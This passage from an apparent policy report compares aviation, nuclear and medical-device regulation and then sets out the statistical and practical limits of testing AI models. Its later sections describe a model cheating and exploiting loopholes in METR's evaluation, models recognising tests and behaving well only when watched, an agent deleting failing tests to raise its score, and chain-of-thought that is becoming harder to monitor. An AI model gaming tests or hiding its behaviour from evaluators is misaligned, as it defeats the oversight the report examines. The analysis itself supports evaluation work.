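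The FAA had certified the MAX as a change to a design it first approved in 1967. Under its *Changed Product Rule*, a manufacturer has to show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, comply with the standards, but doesn't have to show this for the rest. The rule didn't require anyone to analyse every interaction across the whole aeroplane. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but judged it adequate only for separate changes, not for their combined effects or for how new systems interact with old ones and with pilots.

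By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The international team objected that the FAA office supervising Boeing had too few specialists, some with little experience of key technology on the MAX, and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The team did not think delegating this much was unsafe in itself.

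The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing officials mentioned it at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other changes, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing had designed MCAS for a high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but the certification documents did not reflect these changes. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

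Some of the missing information was in Boeing's files. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the rules did not require it to. On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the more aggressive version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully know what MCAS did.

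Accounts differ on whether Boeing deceived the FAA about MCAS. In an email of June 2013, a Boeing employee recorded the concern that if the company emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing described it as an extension of an older system that adjusts the tail. In 2020 the company told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, but accuses it of playing the system down. A regulator can miss a dangerous feature whether or not the company deceives it, because it has hundreds of other changes to review.

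The employees who acted for the FAA did not correct this. One agreed with the plan to present MCAS as part of the older system. In 2016, another raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not adequately change the design, and the employee did not take the concerns to the FAA. The international team heard of signs of undue pressure on such employees, and the inspector general found that Boeing's arrangements did not make them independent enough.

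In a draft survey of FAA employees from early 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. The House investigators also found cases involving other Boeing designs in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with the company.

Supporters of design-based assessment can fairly say that a specialist who studied all of MCAS would probably have asked why it depended on one sensor, but the specialist would have had to rely on Boeing for an accurate description of the system. Supporters of developer-based assessment can say that examining Boeing would have revealed the pressure to avoid extra pilot training. That might have helped the FAA decide where to look, but only an engineering analysis could have shown that MCAS was dangerous. The FAA had delegated much of the engineering analysis without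 making sure that the people doing it were free to report what they found.

According to both Boeing and the FAA, the MAX also complied with the rules, but as with Hibbard's draft rule, compliance did not make the machine safe. The same certification system had still contributed to an excellent safety record. Christopher Hart, who chaired the international team, noted that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years.

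### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about a new design, including details of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings about a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react. These provisions give the regulator more evidence about the product.

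Under other provisions, the FAA now approves the individual company employees who act on its behalf, whereas previously the company chose them. The FAA assigns its own safety advisers to these employees, and a supervisor who interferes with the employees' work can face a civil penalty. Large manufacturers must also run a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards throughout the company.

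The Act also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers reported in February 2024, a month after the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft. They found a gap between senior managers' account of the culture and what other employees experienced, and doubted that staff could always report problems without fear of retaliation. Three years of new rules had not fixed these problems. The inspector general's public record still lists two of the 2021 audit's 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule for new technology, and the other is to improve procedures and records in the FAA group that evaluates how pilots will use an aircraft.

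The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2022 and again in 2025, so the current term ends in 2028. The FAA had separately stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare the defects its inspectors find with those Boeing reports.

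### Reactor designs and the companies that run them

British nuclear regulation separates the two kinds of assessment more clearly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses a reactor design through Generic Design Assessment, which is voluntary and can begin before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. The company offering the design submits a safety case, and ONR's specialists examine it in increasing detail, usually over four or five years. If they are satisfied, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation. The environmental regulators make a parallel decision about waste and pollution.

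Such a review can find a serious weakness before anyone builds the reactor. In 2009, British, French and Finnish regulators objected to the design of the French EPR reactor because its everyday control systems were too closely connected to the systems that keep it safe when those controls fail. A single fault might have disabled both. The designers separated the systems further and added a non-computerised backup to the British version. MCAS had a comparable weakness because it depended on one sensor, but the nuclear regulators had specialists who studied how the systems fitted together.

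When a regulator accepts a design, it is not judging whether any company can build it. ONR accepted the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse, in March 2017, the same week Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy did not make the design any less sound, but nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain.

A company that wants to install and operate a reactor needs a *nuclear site licence* under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. ONR checks whether the company has enough people in the posts that matter for safety, and whether its board controls the decisions it will answer for. The company must also be an "intelligent customer", ONR's term for a company whose own staff understand the reactor well enough to challenge the contractors who build it. The licence has 36 standard conditions, which cover training, maintenance, emergency plans and changes to the organisation,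 among other things. The company cannot transfer the licence.

These questions delayed the licence for Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, even though the design was already familiar. The station will use the same reactor design as Hinkley Point C in Somerset, and ONR had accepted that design in 2012. In 2022, ONR said that the company's application met almost all its requirements, but it withheld the licence because the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land were unresolved. The agreement mattered because it would help determine whether the company could make its own safety decisions. ONR granted the licence in 2024.

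ONR continues to examine the plant after granting a licence. The licensee still needs a safety case for its site, where the cooling water, flood risk and local population may differ from the generic assumptions, and ONR can withhold permission at later stages of construction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can similarly certify a design once, then decide separately whether a particular company may build and run it.

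ONR asks for both kinds of evidence about each piece of software that protects a reactor. The first is "production excellence", proof that the developers followed suitable standards throughout. The second is "independent confidence-building", in which people outside the development team analyse and test the finished software. The developers' records could reassure an inspector about code that has a hidden fault, and tests could miss a fault that better working methods would have prevented.

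### The FDA's attempt to look first at the developer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. It normally reviews new devices one at a time, within a legal framework that dates from 1976. This approach suits software badly because developers may want to fix faults or release improvements every few weeks. In July 2017 the FDA started the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could certify good developers and then ask less about each product. The FDA said it aimed to look at the developer "rather than primarily at the product".

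More than 100 companies expressed interest. The FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They included start-ups and very large companies, and makers of low-risk and high-risk products. The FDA also considered the companies' records of quality, so the nine were not a typical sample of the industry.

The central part of the scheme was the *excellence appraisal*. A team with experts in software, clinical practice, device review, compliance and business operations spent three or four days with a company and judged it against five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. The appraisers asked staff to demonstrate their work on real products and to show with figures that their methods worked, whereas an ordinary audit checks whether staff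 follow the written procedures. The FDA eventually collected 250 such measures, including ones on complaints, defects, security and how often a company had to withdraw an update.

A certified company would then go through a shorter product review. The FDA hoped to let some lower-risk products go on sale without a review, although its plan for testing the scheme, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), acknowledged that this would need new legislation. After a product went on sale, the company would monitor its performance and share the data.

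The FDA tested the idea against ordinary review, using products it had already assessed. Staff combined selected parts of each original application with a mock appraisal summary, and experienced reviewers considered whether they could reach a decision from this smaller package. The FDA reported in 2019 that they generally said they could. The test was weak because the team had compiled the mock summary from site visits and public comments, so it was not an appraisal of the company whose product was under review. The reviewers' belief that they could reach a decision also doesn't show that the decision would be right.

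The FDA then tried the shorter review alongside the ordinary one on new applications, but only the ordinary review determined whether a product could be sold. The results were less encouraging. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that information about a company's methods gave reviewers useful context. But reviewers varied in how much of the withheld product information they needed to reach a result comparable to that of the ordinary review. They also found it essential to see evidence linking the software's clinical performance to its intended use.

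The final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concludes that an appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The FDA could not yet identify even which low-risk devices it could safely approve based on an appraisal alone. A company that is excellent at managing software may still have an algorithm that misses a disease in some patients, and an inspector can discover this only from evidence about the algorithm.

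Because information about a company's methods could apply to several of its products, the appraisals might spare the company from submitting the same material for each one. The FDA also learned more from figures that showed whether a process worked over time than from reading the written procedure. But the early appraisals had no preset criteria, and their results were too vague to support a regulatory decision. Reviewers did best with either a bare statement that a company had passed or a detailed account of the appraisal, because a summary in between left them with more questions.

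The law severely limited the experiment. A federal agency needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, so the pilot had nine companies. The FDA could not make the companies provide anything that existing law did not require. It could formally use the scheme only for *De Novo* applications, a route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. An approval by this route sets conditions for later devices of the same kind, so special conditions for a precertified company would also have bound competitors that had never been appraised. Few products were suitable, and the FDA concluded that it could not practically run the scheme under its existing powers.

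The pilot therefore leaves partly open whether good processes produce safe software, which was the FDA's starting premise. A proper test would compare companies' appraisal results with later defects or injuries, across many companies of varying quality. The pilot had only nine volunteer companies with few eligible products, so it could not provide that test. It is better evidence about what reviewers still needed to know after examining a good developer.

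Three months after the final report, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power that combines the two approaches. A company can now submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device, listing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA has since issued guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

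### How the work divides

| Regulator | Evidence about the product | Evidence about the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| FAA (United States) | Type certificate for the design; airworthiness certificate for each aircraft | Production certificate; supervision of employees with delegated authority |
| EU Aviation Safety Agency | Type certificate for the design | Approval of the design organisation, whose record affects how much the agency inspects |
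| Aviation regulators using DO-178C | Tests of the code | Plans, independent reviews, records of changes |
| ONR (United Kingdom) | Generic Design Assessment; safety case for the site | Nuclear site licence |
| FDA, Pre-Cert pilot | Clinical performance and cybersecurity | Excellence appraisal |

Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators all examine the organisation, so the common claim that engineering inspectors examine only the product is wrong. It is closer to the truth for individual dangerous products. No aviation or nuclear regulator lets a company skip the assessment of a new airliner or reactor because its earlier ones were good, and the FDA could not justify letting a company do so for novel medical software.

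Regulators rely on evidence about the organisation mainly for what they cannot learn by examining a finished design. An aircraft factory has to build the thousandth copy to the same standard as the first, and a nuclear operator has to maintain a reactor for perhaps 60 years. Regulators also use evidence about how complex software was developed, because they cannot run enough tests on it. The organisation's record can also help them decide where to focus their limited time, as it does in Europe.

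These assessments cover competence and procedures much more than good faith. Regulators require a second person to check the work, they protect that person from pressure, and they keep the power to inspect things themselves, rather than trying to judge a manager's intentions. These safeguards can fail badly when the second person works for the manufacturer and the regulator has too few experts to notice a problem, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Deliberate cheating, like Volkswagen's in emissions tests, is harder to guard against this way.

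These cases show what regulators do, but they are weaker evidence about what works best. Aviation's safety record depends on pilots, airlines, air traffic control and accident investigation as well as certification, so nobody can say how much of it comes from inspecting designs or from inspecting companies.

### What does not carry over to AI

Aviation inspectors work from standards that engineers have revised after decades of accidents and research, and AI inspectors have no equivalent design rules. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, but nobody can point to the weights that make a chatbot refuse to help with a poison. The standard's measures of test coverage are also uninformative for a neural network, which repeats the same few arithmetic operations on every input. One question may run nearly all of its code, so the developer could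 report full coverage after a handful of tests and know almost nothing about the model's behaviour. Aviation engineers recognise the problem and have spent years drafting a separate standard for machine learning.

The older industries also know much more about how their products fail. Engineers can assign a DO-178C level to a piece of software only because they can work out what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. A reactor's designer can list events such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and calculate the result of each. These lists are never complete, and Boeing's engineers badly misjudged how pilots would respond to MCAS. But a frontier model has no single function to start such a list from. The FDA judges the risk of medical software by its intended use, while people may use the same general-purpose model to write a poem, run a company's accounts or attack a computer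 network.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft or reactors. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, and a British reactor assessment takes about as long. Even at that pace, the documents for MCAS were not kept up to date with its design. If an inspector had begun a five-year review of an AI model in 2021, nobody would still have been using the model when the review ended.

The FDA's change control plans are the most promising of these arrangements for AI, because medical software changes faster than aircraft. An AI developer could agree in advance which changes it may make and which tests it must repeat after each one. But when the FDA approves such a plan, it assumes the company can predict what a change will affect. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also changed its answers on unrelated subjects, and repeating only the coding tests would have missed this.

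## How much testing and internal inspection can show about a trained AI system

Even if a developer gives the regulator the right model and hides nothing, the regulator still has to decide what it can conclude when the model passes every test. A few hundred tests can show a good deal about failures that happen often but much less about rare ones, for reasons that safety engineers worked out more than 30 years ago. AI systems add further difficulties.

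### The arithmetic of a clean result

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures in n tests can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

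Whether a failure rate of one in a million is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does and how many people use the system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use answer billions a day. At that failure rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day fails 1,000 times a day. A regulator might accept that many failures if they were bad recipes, but not if they were working instructions for a chemical weapon.

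*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
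|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts would almost certainly fail AdvBench, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model's rate is below 1%. A model with a rate of one in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence against faults that rare. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A developer with a clean AdvBench result can claim an upper bound of about one in 174 on its model's rate of harmful answers, and should publish that number instead of reporting only that it saw none.

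### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from the requirement that no such failure be expected in the combined working life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the aircraft of a modern type make up to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

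By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system meets the limit of one failure per billion hours. That would take one copy of the system about 342,000 years, or 1,000 copies 342 years. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

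Fixing each fault as it appears does not help enough, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give the test record of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence in the repair through testing requires running the software for a long time again.

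Littlewood and Strigini also considered an observer who starts with no other knowledge of the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion, or already have strong beliefs about the software from another source. They therefore concluded, as Butler and Finelli did, that testing alone could not show such reliability.

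Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of use, but thought their basic message still held. The doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the *test oracle*, the program or person that judges each result, was right. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because the feasible amount of testing varies between systems.

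AI models are in some ways easier to test than flight computers, because a developer can run many copies at once and a test may last seconds. Collecting three million answers from a chatbot is a large test, but a frontier developer can afford it. For AI, running enough tests is easier than meeting the other conditions behind the rule of three, which are that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that somebody can tell a failure from a success.

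### Prompts that resemble each other and not the users

Testers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is how strongly results from the same template agree. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

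A model can give different answers to identical prompts, so a tester who samples each prompt only once can easily underestimate the risk. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests on a small model from the Gemma family. The failure rate was about 5.5% even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words.

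Published results often lack the numbers needed for this arithmetic. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported four flagged prompts out of 328. According to Kaur, the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful answers. That number would have been more useful because users receive answers. Kaur looked at nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result with exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials.

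Even precise counts may measure different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results from several developers. OpenAI's result counted repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. An inspector cannot apply the rule of three to these numbers as if they all counted independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator may also be a small nonzero rate that the developer rounded down. The comparison covers only one selected result per developer, so it does not show how common these problems are.

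Representativeness is harder to fix. If a model fails only on questions in Welsh, it can pass a million tests in English and still fail everyone who asks in Welsh. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to one another, while test prompts compared with real queries scored under 0.06. Some difference is expected, because the test sets are meant to resemble attacks and the real queries were mostly ordinary. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so people outside the developers can't easily check how well the test sets match them.

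Attackers also search for prompts that make the system fail, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against them. If one wording in ten million makes the system fail, an ordinary user will almost never find it by chance, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to use a small test to predict risk in a much larger set of prompts. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer instead of only recording whether one occurred. That probability may be one in 10,000 for a prompt that the model seems to refuse. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test to the riskiest prompt in the larger set.

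The extrapolation relies on a pattern Jones and colleagues found in p, the probability of a harmful answer to the riskiest prompt expected among n prompts. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, so a developer could estimate, without running the larger tests, that the rate would be about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

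One forecasting method, when given 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of its misuse forecasts. Across all its tests of the worst prompt, it underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The experiments used models from 2024, and the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts in the imagined deployment. The method can therefore extend the results of a representative test to many more prompts, but it cannot correct for test prompts that differ from those in actual use. An error of a factor of ten may also be too large for a regulator with a strict limit.

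### Abilities that a test does not draw out

Many AI evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. A low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's best performance, which they can try to do by writing better prompts, supplying tools or training the model further for the task. This process is called *elicitation*. A model that fails at a hacking task may succeed with better tools, and a criminal may have more time to find them than the testers had.

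*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions behind an evaluation that finds no dangerous ability. One is that the testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. Another is that a model can't do the dangerous task unless it can also do the *proxy task*, the safer task testers use in its place. If a model could do the dangerous task some other way, failing the proxy task proves little.

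Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider the assumptions behind safety tests easier to defend for misuse than for harm that a model causes by acting on its own. To test for misuse, a developer can give experts more access than any outsider would get, such as a version without safeguards. If those experts fail to cause harm with it, most criminals probably will too. No similar comparison exists for a model acting alone, which might find a method that no person had considered. Barnett and Thiergart want the law to stop development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. A regulator who thinks that too severe could still require developers to publish their assumptions, which would give reviewers specific claims to challenge.

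Kaur suggests that developers measure how good the testers are by building a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and seeing how often the testing team detects it. Suppose an expert team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of its campaigns against acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, and two independent failures are 81 times as likely. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, one failure is only 1.5 times as likely. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur says that almost no developer publishes the real ones. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, because every prompt depends on the answers to the earlier ones.

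Elicitation takes time, which outside testers often lack. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but received four business days, and narrowed its assessment to fit. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

### METR's three answers

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a test result can depend on the test oracle. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. It gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol often broke the rules or exploited loopholes, and METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any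 other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but removed so much data on long tasks that the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

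A regulator who required extra safeguards above 40 hours would have made opposite decisions under different scoring rules. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But it may be able to do the task and have found an easier way to score, so the lowest figure could understate its ability. The evaluation was meant to measure the model's ability and did not establish it, but it did find that the model exploits loopholes in tests, which is useful to know because it may also exploit them at work.

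### Tests that a model recognises

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave differently, so its behaviour in tests may not be representative. This ability can arise without anyone designing it, because test prompts often look artificial and training may reward a model for noticing what a question is meant to test.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the results place no bound on its behaviour elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind do not help because they only confirm how the model behaves when tested. An inspector usually does not know what fraction of the tests the model recognised.

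Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models had become so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested. More hopefully, he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models, when they cheat at a task, are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

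Selsam and Mallen may both be right. Selsam describes a method that is becoming less reliable, while Mallen draws an inference from all its results so far, which include many cases of models misbehaving in tests. A model that always hid its faults from testers would not have produced so many examples. This is some reassurance about today's models, but it gets weaker if later models misbehave less in tests, since they could be either behaving better or recognising tests more often.

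Records of real use partly avoid the problem, because they involve no test for the model to detect. They are also, by definition, representative of real use. But an inspector who relies on them learns about a fault only after release, and reading customers' conversations raises privacy concerns.

### What knowledge of the design would add

Regulators certify airliner software without a billion hours of testing, and airliners fly safely. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers get the missing confidence from understanding the design. Suppose reviewers have examined how the software works and are 95% confident that it has no faults. If it then runs for n hours of testing without failure, they can expect roughly another 10n hours without failure. Testing alone would justify expecting only about another n hours, at even odds.

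The regulator can also ask for the evidence in stages. In the first year after release, a small fleet might fly 100,000 hours, and for that the reviewers need only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. Ten copies could do that in about six weeks. Experience from the first year then serves as evidence for the second, when more aircraft are flying. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car specialist, objects that this exposes early customers to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but think the practice is justified if the initial confidence is well founded.

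They do not think anyone can have such confidence in a trained model, because its workings are too opaque for this kind of review. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds that the maker of a general-purpose model often does not know where customers will use it, so it cannot list the hazards either.

Like the National Research Council committee, Bloomfield and Rushby would make safety depend on simpler components, in their case *guards* that check the model's actions. If a model issues a dangerous command one time in 1,000, and a guard misses one such command in 1,000, the whole system would fail one time in a million. Testers could establish each rate with about 3,000 trials with no or almost no failures, a thousandth of the number they would need to establish the combined rate.

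The multiplication is valid only if the guard's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and found that the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. An input that causes one program to fail is probably difficult, and so more likely to cause another to fail. The risk is greater if the guard is itself a language model with similar training. A guard can block payments above $1,000 without AI, but it probably needs AI to recognise a dangerous chemistry lesson.

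### Looking inside the model

Researchers in *interpretability* study models' internal activity to try to supply some of the missing understanding. The experiments on emergent misalignment are among the field's better results of 2025 and 2026. Nadaf found internal directions associated with recklessness and showed that removing them prevented the misaligned answers. The removal matters more, because a pattern can accompany bad behaviour without causing it.

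Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that helped predict whether a fine-tuned copy would become misaligned. An inspector could use such a feature to check a model for misalignment without guessing which question would expose it. Inspectors might also use internal measurements to tell whether a model treats a test differently from ordinary work, which would help them detect evaluation awareness.

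These findings are still a long way from what Bloomfield and Rushby's reviewers know about flight software. In each experiment, the researchers had created the fault or knew roughly what it was before they looked for its traces, whereas an inspector of a new model has to find faults that nobody has described. The label on a direction is also the researcher's interpretation, and activity that seems to represent recklessness in one set of texts may represent something else in another. Finding a dangerous pattern is good evidence of a problem, particularly if removing it changes the behaviour, but finding none may only mean that the inspector looked for the wrong ones.

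A tester can use Kaur's arithmetic to calculate how much a clean result on 520 prompts should change a regulator's mind, but nobody can yet do the same for a clean interpretability report. Inspectors could begin by measuring how often their methods find faults that researchers have planted. The next section discusses such tests for hidden objectives.

*Training records* can show that test questions appeared in the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memorisation. They also show which behaviour earned a reward, so an inspector who sees that the scoring program could be fooled knows to test for cheating. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training can show when a behaviour began. But the GPT-4o experiments suggest that a model's behaviour can't be reliably predicted from its training data alone, so training records are more useful for choosing tests than for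 replacing them.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, the *chain of thought*, can be long, and a developer may show users only a summary. An inspector with access to the original, as METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, can read it or have another model flag anything suspicious.

An inspector can use a system's written reasoning to distinguish between explanations that fit the same action. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test because it judged the test obsolete, or because doing so would raise its score. If the agent wrote that removing the test would make the results look better, the inspector has evidence for the second explanation that finished answers alone would not provide. Written reasoning is also the easiest of the three kinds of white-box evidence for an official to understand, because it is in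 ordinary language.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its computation. The model can reach an answer for reasons it does not write down, and the steps it writes may not be the ones that determined the answer. Incriminating text is therefore stronger evidence than innocent text. How useful it is to read this reasoning also depends on how the developer trains the model, and can change from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

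A regulator can quantify this loss. Suppose a monitor catches a fraction s of the cases in which a model reasons about doing something forbidden. If it flags nothing in n independent and representative records, the upper bound on the rate of such cases is about 3/(s × n). With 10,000 records and a monitor that catches 90% of cases, the bound is about one in 3,000. If the monitor catches only 10%, the bound rises to about one in 333, even though the inspector sees the same clean report. If nobody has measured s, the regulator cannot calculate a bound from the report.

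Sceptics can argue that written reasoning gives developers only a temporary advantage in checking models, and that they are already losing it, just as better models are making ordinary tests less representative. An inspector could then face a model that passes every test and writes nothing suspicious, and be unable to tell whether it is safe. The hopeful reading is that developers noticed the change because they can still measure it, and that they can choose training methods that keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI's statement supports the sceptics on the direction of change in one model, but it does not show that monitoring has stopped working or that the trend will continue. A regulator who relies on this evidence should ask for a new measurement of s with each model, because the previous model's figure may no longer apply.

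## What inspection can establish when the builder is not trusted

The earlier calculations about testing were based on the assumption that the developer had supplied the right model and concealed nothing. An inspector who doubts this can sometimes make up for it by inspecting more thoroughly, just as a jeweller who can assay gold doesn't need to know whether the seller is honest. Regulators and arms inspectors have dealt with untrustworthy builders for decades, and have sometimes caught them without their help. More often, the inspectors still needed something from the builder, such as the data behind a test or an assurance that the inspected product was the one in use.

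### Volkswagen's diesel cars

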